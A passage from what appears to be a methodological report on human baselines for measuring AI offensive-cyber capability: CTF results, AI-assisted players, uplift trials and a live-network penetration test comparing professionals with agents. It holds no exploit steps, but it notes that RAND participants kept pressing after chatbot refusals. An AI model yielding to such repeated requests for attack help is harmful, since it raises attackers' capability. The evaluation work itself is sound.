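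Open competitions attract pupils, students and people who try only a couple of challenges, so a model that outranks them may still be far below the people whose skills matter for serious attacks. Speed comparisons partly address this concern. Petrov and Volkov found that the AI teams kept pace with the fastest human teams, which included a player with years of experience on internationally ranked teams. But Palisade had chosen the challenges to suit agents.

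Results from contests for experts are better evidence, and in early 2025 they supported the sceptic. Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF, and nothing a week later at the qualifier for DEF CON CTF, where the best players compete for places in the final. Its zero at PlaidCTF tied it with most of the field. A score of zero also makes the rank useless, because a model that nearly solved several challenges would place the same as one that couldn't open the files.

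Later that year, Reworr and colleagues entered GPT-5 in three competitions. It came 25th of 368 scoring teams in the ASIS qualifier, 49th of 474 at CorCTF and 43rd of 518 in the snakeCTF qualifier. CTFtime's weights, which indicate how highly players regard an event, were about 96, 82 and 37 respectively. GPT-5 finished in the top 7% at ASIS and the top 8% at snakeCTF, but it should have ranked much higher at snakeCTF if weak opposition explained its results. The challenges also differed, so this is only suggestive evidence against that explanation.

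GPT-5 finished 25th at ASIS, directly between the teams that CTFtime ranked third and seventh in the world. This is weak evidence that it matches them in skill. Teams of that standing would normally expect to finish well above 24th and 26th, so they may have sent only a few players or done just enough to qualify. Under CTFtime's ten-result rule, one poor result has little effect on their ranking. GPT-5 also solved only ten challenges across the three events, so one more or one fewer solve could have changed its place in any of them considerably. Comparing GPT-5 with the whole field is more reliable than comparing it with these two teams.

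In July 2026 the organisers of CODEGATE, a South Korean competition, invited an AI system to their final. The university KAIST had developed it with the forum behind the event. Its opponents in the general division were the previous year's winners and the 19 best teams from the online qualifier. *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승* (김, 2026) reports that it came 18th of 21. In the junior division, where the 20 finalists were under 19 and played alone, it came second. The contrast shows how much a system's rank depends on its opponents.

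The system received no human help during the event, and its rank changed by the hour. An earlier dispatch, 김 (2026), in *[현장] "KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경"*, placed it 18th after one hour and 7th after four. Challenges were worth fewer points as more teams solved them, and an organiser said that many teams had found answers but were holding them back to check them. The scoreboard therefore understated the human teams' progress in the early hours, when the AI was climbing. Some of those teams also had their own AI models. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, attributes victory in the final to combining several such models.

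The hardest contests were also still difficult for agents in spring 2026. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reported in April that AI could not solve most challenges by itself at DEF CON CTF or hxp, another competition for experts. However, agents could apparently solve the cryptography challenges at hxp the previous December.

### First place at BSidesSF

Results at easier events had changed sharply by then. At BSidesSF, a San Francisco competition with easy to medium challenges, only one team had come close to solving everything in 2025. In March 2026, 16 of 688 teams solved all 52 challenges, and at least 25 teams solved each challenge. An agent built by the company Veria Labs came first, but Shapira (2026), in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, points out that it had the same score as 15 other teams and won on the tie-break.

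Speed broke ties, and it had come to depend largely on infrastructure. Include Security reports that the top ten teams had fully automated their play. Their software watched for new challenges, started several agents on each one and submitted the flags. Veria Labs ran different models in parallel, with another model passing useful findings between them. Beating such a team requires more and better agents, and more money.

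Veria Labs' *CTF Agent* says that the company's founders, members of the top-ranked American CTF team of 2024 and 2025, built the winning agent in a weekend. Their experience may have helped them design it, so the result doesn't show what a novice could achieve with the same models. A less specialised project did well at another event that year. Claw-Stack's *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* describes a team of agents that ran unattended at BearcatCTF, solved 40 of 44 challenges and came 20th of 362.

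By 2026, an AI's place on a public scoreboard no longer showed how it compared with people working without AI. In Include Security's account, a player who came fifth at BSidesSF in 2025, competing solo, estimated that the same unaided effort would have earned about 75th place a year later. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams at a larger Hack The Box event in 2026 had registered AI agents.

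## Human players who use AI

A scoreboard shows which account submitted a flag and when, but not whether a person or an AI found it. Evaluators could ignore this when teams had to solve every challenge themselves. Now that players can hand a challenge to an AI agent, the standings mix human and machine results in unknown proportions. If a model places 20th, evaluators can't tell from the standings how many of the 19 results above it came from people rather than other models.

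### Dating the change

The longest record comes from PicoCTF. CyLab Academy, which runs the contest, compared results from 2021 to 2026 and found a sharp change in 2026. The median first solve time for hard challenges fell to 5 minutes, from between 40 and 340 minutes in earlier years. Solve rates on those challenges rose from 5–7% to above 18%. Teams ranked sixth to fiftieth had previously solved between 71% and 92% of the hard challenges. In 2026 every team in that range solved all of them, and the top fifty teams tied on points.

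CyLab Academy had no record of the tools that players used, so it inferred the cause by elimination. Leaked flags usually produce a late cluster of solves among weaker teams, whereas these solves began as soon as the contest opened. CyLab Academy also maintains that the challenges were no easier than before. This claim is harder to accept without other evidence, because nobody gave the old and new challenges to the same people. But BSidesSF, whose challenges were written by different people, had a similar jump in complete scores that year, and it is unlikely that both contests became easier at the same time.

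*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reports that players widely noticed a step change around January and February 2026. It links the change to models that could take in a whole challenge, its source code and a long record of tool output at once. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a former member of a leading international team, attributes the change to Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Code, which together made it trivial to start an agent on every challenge.

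Players already commonly used AI when it was weaker. At BSidesSF in 2025, Include Security's player saw that almost half the room had ChatGPT open, though it was only good at easy challenges then. In 2023, PicoCTF solves began to cluster in the first 24 hours of the competition. Results from 2023 to 2025 therefore probably include some work done by AI, mostly on the easier challenges. Results from 2026 include much more, at every level except the hardest.

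### Two fields at NeuroGrid

In November 2025 Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event with 36 challenges, in which teams registered as either human-only or AI-augmented. The AI-augmented teams ran agents under human oversight, so the event compared people using AI with people who said they were not using it. According to Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, 46% of the 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one challenge solved at least one, compared with 73% of the 120 AI-augmented teams that did so. The AI-augmented teams' overall solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams, but the ratio fell to 2.3 for the top 10% of each group and 1.69 for the top 5%.

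The figure of 3.2 depends on the averaging method. Hack The Box averaged the ratios for each challenge, so a challenge that 5% of AI teams and 1% of human teams solved counts as a fivefold advantage, even though few teams solved it. Its other figures imply a lower ratio. Among teams with at least one flag, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges on average and human-only teams 16%. Including the active teams that solved nothing lowers these averages to about 20% and 7%, a ratio of 2.7.

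Nobody assigned teams to NeuroGrid's AI and human-only fields, although Hack The Box calls the event a controlled comparison. A team that enters the AI field has probably built an agent and wants it to do well. The human-only field may have attracted more people who open one file and leave, and more than half of its active teams scored nothing. This selection could account for much of the gap between the fields. Any secret AI use by human-only teams would instead have narrowed the gap, and Hack The Box describes no check for it. The ratio compares the groups that chose to enter each field, and measuring what AI adds to a given player requires random assignment, as in RAND's trial of AI access.

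The falling ratio near the top is also hard to interpret. Hack The Box takes it to mean that AI adds less to elite players, which may be true, but part of the fall comes from how the ratio is calculated. If half of the leading human teams solve a challenge, the ratio for that challenge cannot exceed 2. The top 5% of the active AI field also contains only six teams.

The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. Hack The Box presents this as evidence that creativity "remains a human stronghold", but there were 958 human teams and 120 AI teams, and the best team from a larger group will tend to score higher even if the two groups are equally good. Better evidence of a limit on the AI teams is that there were three challenges none of them solved.

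Reports conflict on how fast AI teams were. Hack The Box compared median solve times on each challenge and found that AI teams were 43% faster across all teams with a solve, and about four times as fast in the top 5%. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that AI teams were marginally slower on average across all solving teams. A few very late solves by AI teams could explain both results, because they would raise the mean but barely change the median.

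Hack The Box sells training to companies, and its report on NeuroGrid tells heads of security to "Stop Hiring Like It's 2025". It treats the rank bands as career stages, from early career to elite, without giving any data on the players' jobs. It recommends training staff to use AI where AI did well and investing in people where they did well, so almost any result would have supported buying more training. The counts come from the platform's own records and seem believable, but the staffing advice deserves little weight.

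### Agents among the strongest teams

In 2026, Hack The Box let AI compete alongside the other entrants in the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, its contest for corporate security teams. Its report *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* counts 93 designated agent accounts in 54 teams. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had at least one, compared with 16 of the next 75. Agents may have improved those teams' results, or strong teams may have adopted agents sooner. Hack The Box acknowledges that the association doesn't establish cause.

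The agent accounts submitted 4.2% of the flags, which is a lower bound on AI's contribution because a player who copies an agent's answer into an ordinary account counts as a human. Teams with an agent account didn't necessarily rely on it, since only 46 of the 93 agent accounts were active.

The trend over three years is less abrupt than at PicoCTF. The median solve came 26.1 hours into the event in 2024, 16.3 hours in 2025 and 13.8 hours in 2026, so most of the speedup came before the 2026 event. The number of teams that solved every challenge rose mostly in the last year, from two in 2024 and three in 2025 to 15 in 2026. The challenges, the competitors and their preparation also changed, and Hack The Box says it cannot isolate a single cause from its data.

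### What players do with an assistant

Tang and colleagues recorded how people use AI under competition pressure. At their university event, 41 of the 95 competitors agreed to use an assistant that logged every exchange. Most of them expected to work with it by trial and error, but they most often pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". They almost never rejected a command that the assistant suggested, and the median time before they came back with the output was 23 seconds, which leaves little time to think.

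Experience with AI partly made up for a lack of hacking knowledge. Among participants who reported little hacking knowledge but a lot of AI experience, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. Among those with neither hacking knowledge nor AI experience, 85% solved one challenge or none. The groups were small and participants rated themselves, but the results suggest that a team's score now partly reflects how well it delegates work to AI.

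The best of the four autonomous agents would have beaten all but one of the human teams. Tang and colleagues conclude that players' poor prompts often limited the AI more than its reasoning did. This is plausible, but the agents had up to three attempts at each challenge and ran their own commands, while players had to pass output back and forth. The study had no control group without AI, so it cannot show how much the assistant raised players' scores.

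### Separate scoreboards and bans

Organisers have tried to bring back competition without AI, mostly by asking players to limit their use of it. KalmarCTF let teams declare low AI use and appear on a separate scoreboard, which players praised in comments on CTFtime. UMassCTF's *"Old Fashioned" Division* (2026) describes a similar arrangement based on an honour system. The division bans autonomous agents but encourages chatbots for questions, scripts and debugging, so even if every team follows the rules, the results measure people with some AI help.

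Neither event offered prizes for these scoreboards, so players had less reason to cheat but also less reason to enter. One player told Macaulay and colleagues that a human-only division elsewhere had drawn little interest because there was no reward for entering. As at NeuroGrid, the players who do enter are self-selected and may be better or worse than those who stayed on the main board.

LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans all generative AI, including autocomplete. The organisers say they won't enforce the ban, and point out that a determined player could run a model on a personal laptop.

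RITSEC, another online event, did enforce its rules and banned about a hundred teams. Macaulay and colleagues describe how the organisers requested written solutions, interviewed top teams about the hardest challenges and looked for invented flags, which models often submit but people almost never do. The organisers treated fast solves only as grounds for suspicion, since a fast team may just be good. These methods mainly catch careless teams. *CTFs and AI* (Apvrille, 2026) lists nearly 40 countermeasures and explains how most of them fail. For example, models can also produce the written solutions, teams can wait before submitting a flag, and a phone connection gets round a block on the venue's network. The number of bans is therefore a lower bound on the number of teams that broke the rules.

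It is easier to prove that a team used AI than that it didn't. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that required teams to use AI and submit their conversation logs or a record of the agent's actions. Teams got no credit for a flag that didn't follow from the record. But a log submitted by a team can't rule out that the team also consulted a model on another machine.

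### Players who leave and players who adapt

*The CTF scene is dead* argues that open online contests now measure whether players are willing to use the best models and can afford to run enough of them, as much as they measure skill. It says that strong teams have stopped playing or send fewer people, and that beginners can no longer see themselves progress. The players whom Macaulay and colleagues interviewed describe similar effects. One, who competes at national-team level, found it demotivating that every challenge already had dozens of solves. Another gave up a plan to learn cryptography because the model could do it all. The three interviews illustrate these views but are too few to show how common they are.

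If the best unaided players quit, the human baseline also becomes less representative, because those who remain are a different population. An evaluator could not fix this even by identifying every remaining player who competes without AI.

Apvrille, who helps to organise the contest Ph0wn, disagrees that most players resent AI. In a feedback form after the 2026 event, 80% of respondents had no complaint about it, but players who had given up contests because of AI would not have filled in the form. Fewer than 30% of respondents had a paid AI account, which counts against the claim that money decides everything. On one set of challenges, one team reported a fully automatic solve while three others said AI hadn't helped at all, so using it well evidently takes some skill. Apvrille also says that players understate their AI use in public while organisers see it on every screen, which suggests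 that scoreboards relying on players to declare their AI use may be inaccurate.

In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, Debono (2026) accepts that players will use AI but agrees with the critics that leaderboards increasingly measure token budgets. Debono's company, OtterSec, has offered $100,000 for events with new formats, such as challenges that score how well each team's solution performs against the others. These events might reward skill again, but they would still measure the skill of people using AI.

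### First solves, solve rates and ranks in a mixed field

AI use distorts the three usual human figures at different rates. Suppose a share *a* of *n* teams uses AI. If F_H(t) is the probability that an unaided team solves a challenge within time *t*, and F_A(t) the same for a team with AI, the earlier formula for the probability that nobody has solved it by then becomes

(1 − F_H(t))^((1−a)n) × (1 − F_A(t))^(an)

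If a share *a* of teams use AI, the field's solve rate is the weighted average (1 − *a*)s_H + *a*·s_A, where s_H is the solve rate of teams without AI and s_A is the rate of teams with it. A model that would finish in the top share *q* of an unaided field finishes in the top *a* + (1 − *a*)*q* if every team with AI beats it and AI use is unrelated to skill.

The table applies these formulas to the earlier example of a challenge with 100 teams and a median solve time of 4 hours. Teams with AI are assumed to have a median of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale.

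| Teams using AI | Typical first solve time | Teams finished after one hour | Place of a model that beats 95% of unaided teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 minutes | 8% | Top 5% |
| 1 | 10 minutes | 9% | Top 6% |
| 10 | 5 minutes | 17% | Top 14.5% |
| 50 | 3 minutes | 54% | Top 52.5% |

A single team with AI halves the first solve time but barely changes the other two figures, so first solve time is the first of the three to stop measuring unaided human performance. The model's rank falls most when AI use spreads to teams it would otherwise have beaten. If only the strongest teams adopt agents, as the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark hints, the model may keep its rank while first solve times fall sharply.

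Evaluators cannot easily infer the number of AI users from a solve rate. Suppose unaided teams at PicoCTF still solved 6% of the hard challenges in 2026 and the overall rate was 18%. Teams with AI could then have been 13% of the field if they solved every hard challenge, 27% if they solved half, or the whole field if they solved 18%. An evaluator who doesn't know how well the aided teams did cannot remove their effect from the overall rate.

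### Earlier results as a frozen baseline

Results from before AI became useful to players still show how people performed on the challenges of the time. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Macaulay and colleagues report that it at first gave players little more than quick scripts. Most of the Cybench tasks come from events between 2022 and 2024, so AI probably had little effect on their first solve times.

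Old challenges are hard to use with new models, which may have seen the solutions in training. The strongest models also solve nearly all of Cybench. New challenges avoid both problems, but there is no field of players working without AI to compare with. An evaluator also can't assume that a model's rank on old challenges would hold on new ones. A model that would have beaten 95% of teams on the challenges of 2022 might do better or worse against the same people on those of 2026, some of which were designed to resist AI. Comparing the two years would require challenges that people solved before 2023 and that nobody has published since, which are rare because CTF challenges are customarily published.

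Small competitions without AI are still held in person, where someone can watch the screens. EPFL (2026) reports that LakeCTF's final had 80 people competing in ten teams for eight hours under a full ban on AI, and that players enjoyed it. Supervision isn't perfect. Macaulay and colleagues mention a locked-down British final where a competitor still reached an AI feature through a search page. Some of LakeCTF's tasks, such as retrieving a plastic duck from a paddling pool with a piece of string, are also no use for testing a model. Ten strong teams' results on the other tasks could show whether an agent falls short of elite players, but ten teams are too few to show where it ranks among hackers in general.

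## Timed experts and other purpose-built human trials

Trials in which evaluators recruit and time people themselves are much smaller than public competitions. The research institute RAND had 157 participants in its trial of AI access, and a Stanford study had ten penetration testers, professionals who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. In a small trial, each decision about recruitment, conditions and pay can noticeably shift the human baseline.

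### Choosing and screening the participants

The evaluator first decides which group the participants should represent, since two groups of competent people can differ greatly in speed on the same task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed programmers on problems in the software of METR, their research non-profit. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

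Measuring how much a model helps beginners requires beginners as participants, while testing whether an agent could do a professional attacker's work requires professionals. In practice, evaluators mostly take the people they can reach. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of AI's effect on human performance. Most of the trials had recruited through partner organisations, social media or targeted invitations. Evaluators can hardly recruit criminals or military hackers, so their participants stand in for attackers who may have different skills and far more reason to persist.

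Organizers next check that participants have the skills the trial requires. The easiest way is to ask them, as Meta did in 2024 when it tested its model Llama 3 405B. According to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), 141 employees volunteered, 97 were eligible and 62 finished. Meta sorted those 62 into 31 experts and 31 technical non-experts based on their self-reported jobs, competitions and certificates.

*Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* (2026) examines two stricter checks, the well-known OSCP hacking certificate and a custom CTF test. The project screened 269 candidates and kept 61, who then spent two days attacking a simulated network. Certificate holders got further than the others. The CTF test also predicted progress, but only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.344. It explained 5.2% of the variation beyond what the certificate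 explained. These figures probably understate how useful screening is, because the project had already screened out the weakest candidates.

A certificate is better evidence that someone can attempt the work than that they will do it well. The Stanford study, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026), lists the qualifications of its ten participants. Five held the OSCP, and they came 1st, 4th, 5th, 9th and 10th among the humans. Self-assessment predicted rank slightly better. Of the four who rated their overall hacking skill at 8 out of 10, three took the top three human places and the other came seventh.

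### Tools, instructions and time limits

To compare people with an agent, the evaluator gives both the same starting point. Lin and colleagues gave each participant a virtual machine running Kali Linux, the same set-up the agents used. Everyone attacked the same range of addresses and had an account with a student's permissions.

Identical tools can still suit the humans or the AI agent better. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that they could reach through a graphical interface, but the Stanford agent, ARTEMIS, handled such interfaces badly and missed it. On an older server, the people gave up because the page would not load in modern browsers, while ARTEMIS got in from the command line.

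Instructions are harder to match for humans and agents. The agents were briefly told to find, exploit and log every vulnerability they could. The professionals were told to work as they normally would and give a client the best value, which included prioritising severe problems. But Lin and colleagues scored technical complexity as well as severity, so a professional who followed this advice by ignoring an intricate but unimportant flaw would have lost points.

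A trial's time limit determines which human abilities it can detect. Meta gave participants one hour without the model and one hour with it. RAND gave its participants eight hours, and Lin and colleagues asked for at least ten hours of work within a four-day access period. Most commercial penetration tests last one to two weeks, so even ten hours favours quick discoveries over patient work. If someone runs out of time, the evaluator learns only that the task takes that person longer than the limit, which complicates any average.

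An equal time limit doesn't guarantee equal effort either. The professionals submitted findings throughout their time, but OpenAI's Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and another agent, CyAgent, after just under two hours. ARTEMIS could run for 16 hours, and Lin and colleagues scored the first ten. It ran nearly three sub-agents at once on average, so it did far more than ten hours of machine work in that time.

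### Pay and working time

The fee may be a recruited expert's only incentive. An hourly rate gives participants no financial reason to hurry, and a flat fee gives them no financial reason to keep looking after the first few results. Lin and colleagues paid each participant $2,000, so a professional with 3 valid findings earned the same as one with 13. A bonus for success would bring the conditions closer to those of a competition, but it could distort the times if participants choose their own tasks, because they would have a reason to avoid hard ones.

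Some trials can recruit people who are already motivated to enter an existing event. Tang and colleagues paid their 41 participants only $10 each for about 24 hours, but the participants had already signed up for the competition. Seventeen had never entered one before, so the group represents students trying out a CTF reasonably well but professionals poorly.

A trial that records how long people work needs a definition of work. Lin and colleagues recorded the screen, typing, commands and active windows, and counted people as active if they had typed within a three-minute window. Active time did not correlate with success. The screen recordings suggest that this was because some participants started an automatic scan and came back later for the results, while others investigated by hand in the meantime. Time spent on an unattended scan should be excluded when estimating how much labour an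 attack requires, but included when estimating how soon the attacker will be inside. A trial that records both labour and elapsed time can be used for either estimate.

### Timed completions and estimates

Evaluators can time a person doing the task (a timed completion) or have a qualified person examine it and judge how long it would take (an expert estimate). Published tables often list both in one column headed "human time", though they rest on very different evidence. An estimator who has seen the solution may overlook the hours a solver would lose on wrong approaches.

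Timed completions are expensive, largely because many attempts fail. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, from professionals with an average of about five years' experience. Nearly all of those hours went into 558 attempts at the longer tasks, of which 286 succeeded, so each usable completion time took almost nine hours of work. At $100 an hour, all 2,529 hours would have cost about $250,000. Even then, 21 of the 169 tasks had only a researcher's estimate of the completion time.

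Estimated human times can also distort a trend. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to a programming benchmark that used such estimates, the length of tasks that models could complete appeared to double about every 70 days. On their own tasks, most of which they had timed, it doubled every 143 days over a comparable period. They suspect that the estimates were too short, especially for the easier tasks. Such an error would make earlier, weaker models look worse than they were and progress look faster. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the estimates may explain only part of the gap.

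Language models can estimate human completion times at almost no cost. *BRIDGE* (2026) contains a prompt for estimating how many minutes an experienced security researcher would need for each Cybench task. The prompt includes the competition's difficulty label and reference points, such as 5 to 10 hours for an expert challenge with a complex chain of attacks. The estimates therefore depend partly on numbers the researchers supplied. They may still rank the tasks sensibly, but they are not new evidence about human speed.

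Experts' estimates of how long tasks take are most useful alongside timings. If experts estimate some tasks that other experts have already been timed completing, the evaluator can measure the typical error and adjust the remaining estimates. For example, if the estimates for timed tasks are a third too short, the others can be multiplied by 1.5. The adjustment is least reliable for long tasks, because few people have completed them and the error may grow with task length.

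### AISI's experts

AISI timed experts on its suite of self-contained hacking tasks. These experts represent specialists working on one well-defined problem, such as a piece of reverse engineering. AISI has only a few timings for the six longest tasks, which it rates at eight hours or more.

With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Any claim about how many hours of expert work these models can replace therefore depends on the part of the suite with the least human evidence. A handful of timings might not reveal that an eight-hour estimate should have been five hours, or fifteen.

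AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks on which an agent attempts an attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 14 hours. In a study of models released up to February 2026, the best run completed 22 steps, or 69%. AISI estimated that an expert would need about 6 hours for those steps, or 43% of the total time, and longer for the remaining ten. The 43% figure, unlike the 69%, depends on the accuracy of the time estimates for each step.

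A later version of Mythos Preview completed this range in 6 of 10 attempts. This is strong evidence that it can sustain a long attack, however long a human would take. It is weaker evidence about attacks on real organisations, which AISI expects to take experts from many hours to weeks. The range had no active defenders, and the agent started with access to the network.

### Lyptus Research's ten professionals

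Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, collected human times for a wider range of hacking tasks. Its study grew out of Peters's *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), which covered tasks lasting from half a second to 25 hours. Peters acknowledged that all the longer tasks came from competitions. For the new study, the researchers planned to add tasks based on real vulnerabilities in real software.

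Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, describes a new dataset of 291 tasks alongside seven existing benchmarks, with transcripts of completions and time estimates that ten offensive security professionals calibrated. But The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives 291 as the total for the whole study. On either account, the human evidence mixes completions with estimates, so 291 is not the number of timed completions.

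In its recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, Lyptus Research asked professionals for at least 6 to 12 hours of work, or more than 30 if their skills were a strong match, and offered up to $100 an hour. Ten people working 6 to 30 hours each would supply 60 to 300 hours, or between 12 minutes and about an hour for each of the 291 tasks. That would be enough to time many of the short tasks once, but not many of the tasks that take most of a day. Unless the experts worked far more than the notice indicated, the human times for the longest tasks must be mostly estimates.

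According to the notice, experts would also get tasks matched to their skills. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but it means that a cryptography task, for example, would be timed with a cryptographer, while a model has to attempt every task in every field. A single attacker covering all the fields would probably be slower than the reported times. When Lyptus reports that the best models succeed half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours, that time is for professionals well matched to the task. With ten people spread over so many tasks, the study also provides little evidence of how widely experts differ on the same task.

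### A control group as a human baseline

Most baselines come from studies designed to compare people with AI. Uplift trials also yield a baseline, though their purpose is to measure how much access to a model improves people's results. The evaluator randomly assigns participants to a group that can use AI or a control group that can't, and the difference between the groups' results estimates the uplift. The control group's results provide the baseline because they measure how people of known skill perform without AI, on recorded tasks and within a fixed time.

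Suppose 20% of a control group finish a task, 38% of a group with AI finish it, and an autonomous agent succeeds in 90% of its attempts. The uplift from AI is 18 percentage points, and the agent is 70 points ahead of the control group. Evaluators can compare next year's agent with the same control group without recruiting anyone, if they have kept the task and its conditions. The group with AI can also serve as a baseline for how people perform with the models of the time, but that baseline goes out of date quickly.

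Neither NeuroGrid nor Meta's 2024 trial had such random assignment. All of Meta's participants first worked without the model, then used it on a different challenge. Any improvement could have come from practice or an easier second challenge, and fatigue could have hidden a real benefit.

The baseline in these trials is reliable only if the control group works without AI. Paskov and colleagues found that this is becoming hard to ensure, because people use AI in so much of their ordinary work. Secret use would raise the baseline and shrink the apparent uplift. Paskov and colleagues also list participants' expectations as a problem. People know whether they have a chatbot, and those without one may give up sooner, which would lower the baseline and inflate the apparent uplift. The trials they discussed had a median of 110 participants, so a few people who secretly used AI or gave up early could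 change a result.

### RAND's randomised trial

AISI commissioned RAND to run such a trial on people less skilled than expert hackers, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 novices and technically trained people attempted three attack chains, each a series of steps that made up a complete operation. Half the participants could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

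Nearly everyone failed to complete the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences were generally not statistically significant. The speed ratios also compare only the people who finished, and AI may have affected which people did.

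The lack of a statistically significant result is weak evidence that AI didn't help, because the trial may have been too small to reliably detect even a large effect. If half the participants were novices, split evenly between the two groups, each group would have had about 39 novices. If about 30% of them completed the easiest chain, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points, and the trial would miss a true uplift of 18 points more often than it detected it.

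AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it helped them at every step. If motivation explains part of the difference, the control group's results partly reflect how soon volunteers give up, and a criminal with months to spare and money at stake might get further without AI.

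The models' safeguards also held participants back. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40% of that half, or a fifth of the AI group, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from chatbots as companies offered them in 2025, and can't show what the same people would have achieved with an unrestricted model. It was not designed to study experts and provides little evidence about them. The near-total failure on the harder chains does show that those chains required skills that non-experts did not get from ordinary technical training, a chatbot and eight hours.

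### The same challenges given to Claude Code

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, used that finding as the human baseline for Claude Code, which they ran with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on the same challenges. The agent solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers used plain prompts with no real hacking knowledge in them and intervened only when a process hung.

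The human participants in the trial represent would-be attackers without expert skills, and this result is strong evidence that agents had overtaken them on such tasks by April 2026. It also shows how quickly an uplift trial's finding can become outdated. A reader in May could reasonably have concluded from RAND's trial that AI gave novices little help with complex attacks, and the follow-up appeared less than a month later. The control group's results remained valid and are needed to interpret the new result, because they show that nearly everyone had failed the challenges the agent solved.

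However, the models in the follow-up were newer, and they worked as agents that ran their own commands, whereas the earlier ones were chatbots that advised a person. The follow-up can't separate the effects of these two changes. Tang and colleagues' competition suggests that working as an agent matters a good deal, since agents outscored nearly all the human teams in only about a fifth of the cumulative running time, even though the players also had an AI assistant.

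Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. The prompts were simple enough to make this plausible, but researchers who had run the original trial operated the agent. They knew that the challenges had solutions and could recognise a stalled process. A second trial giving novices the agent and nothing else would test the conclusion directly.

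In at least one case, a model used progress that another model had already made on the target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a finding about attackers, who could build on earlier break-ins. But it is a flaw in the measurement, because the model started further along than the human participants had, which reduced its time and cost. Restoring every target to its original state before each attempt would prevent this. The challenges also had no defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need people or systems that detect the attack and respond.

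### Professionals and agents on a live network

Lin and colleagues ran the trial closest to real working conditions, on a university computer science network with about 8,000 machines in daily use. The ten professionals who took part represent competent penetration testers on a short assignment. Four of them had previously found serious vulnerabilities in software with at least half a million users. The trial compared them with six existing agents and two versions of ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents and a separate module checks each finding before submission.

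Unlike a puzzle with one flag, a live network has an unknown number of weaknesses of unequal importance, so Lin and colleagues scored each valid finding for severity and complexity and added the two scores. Severity ranged from 1 point for a minor observation to 8 for a critical vulnerability. Complexity reflected how hard the problem was to detect and exploit, with a deduction if the entrant confirmed it without exploiting it. In the selected results below, P1 to P8 are individual professionals.

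| Entrant | Findings submitted | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 13 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| P2 | 8 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| P4 | 13 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| P5 | 7 | 7 | 41 | 27.4 | 68.4 |
| P3 | 7 | 7 | 39 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| P8 | 4 | 4 | 29 | 24.0 | 53.0 |
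| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. Its high place doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, because it would also have come second on severity alone and third on the number of valid findings. The top human, P1, came first because the formula also rewards complexity. P4 had as many valid findings as P1 and a much higher severity score, but P1's findings were more complex. P1 had also begun investigating the network from outside before receiving the virtual machine.

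The people were far more reliable. Of their 71 findings, 69 were valid, compared with 15 of the 22 submitted by the two versions of ARTEMIS. In a follow-up test, Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found but it had missed. It found all four at least once, but with the vaguest hints it usually found something less important instead. They conclude that ARTEMIS has more trouble recognising a promising weakness than exploiting one.

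The paper's summary could mislead readers about cost, because it reports the second place and then says that certain versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the professional. The $18.21 version used GPT-5 and beat five of the ten people, one of them by only 0.2 points.

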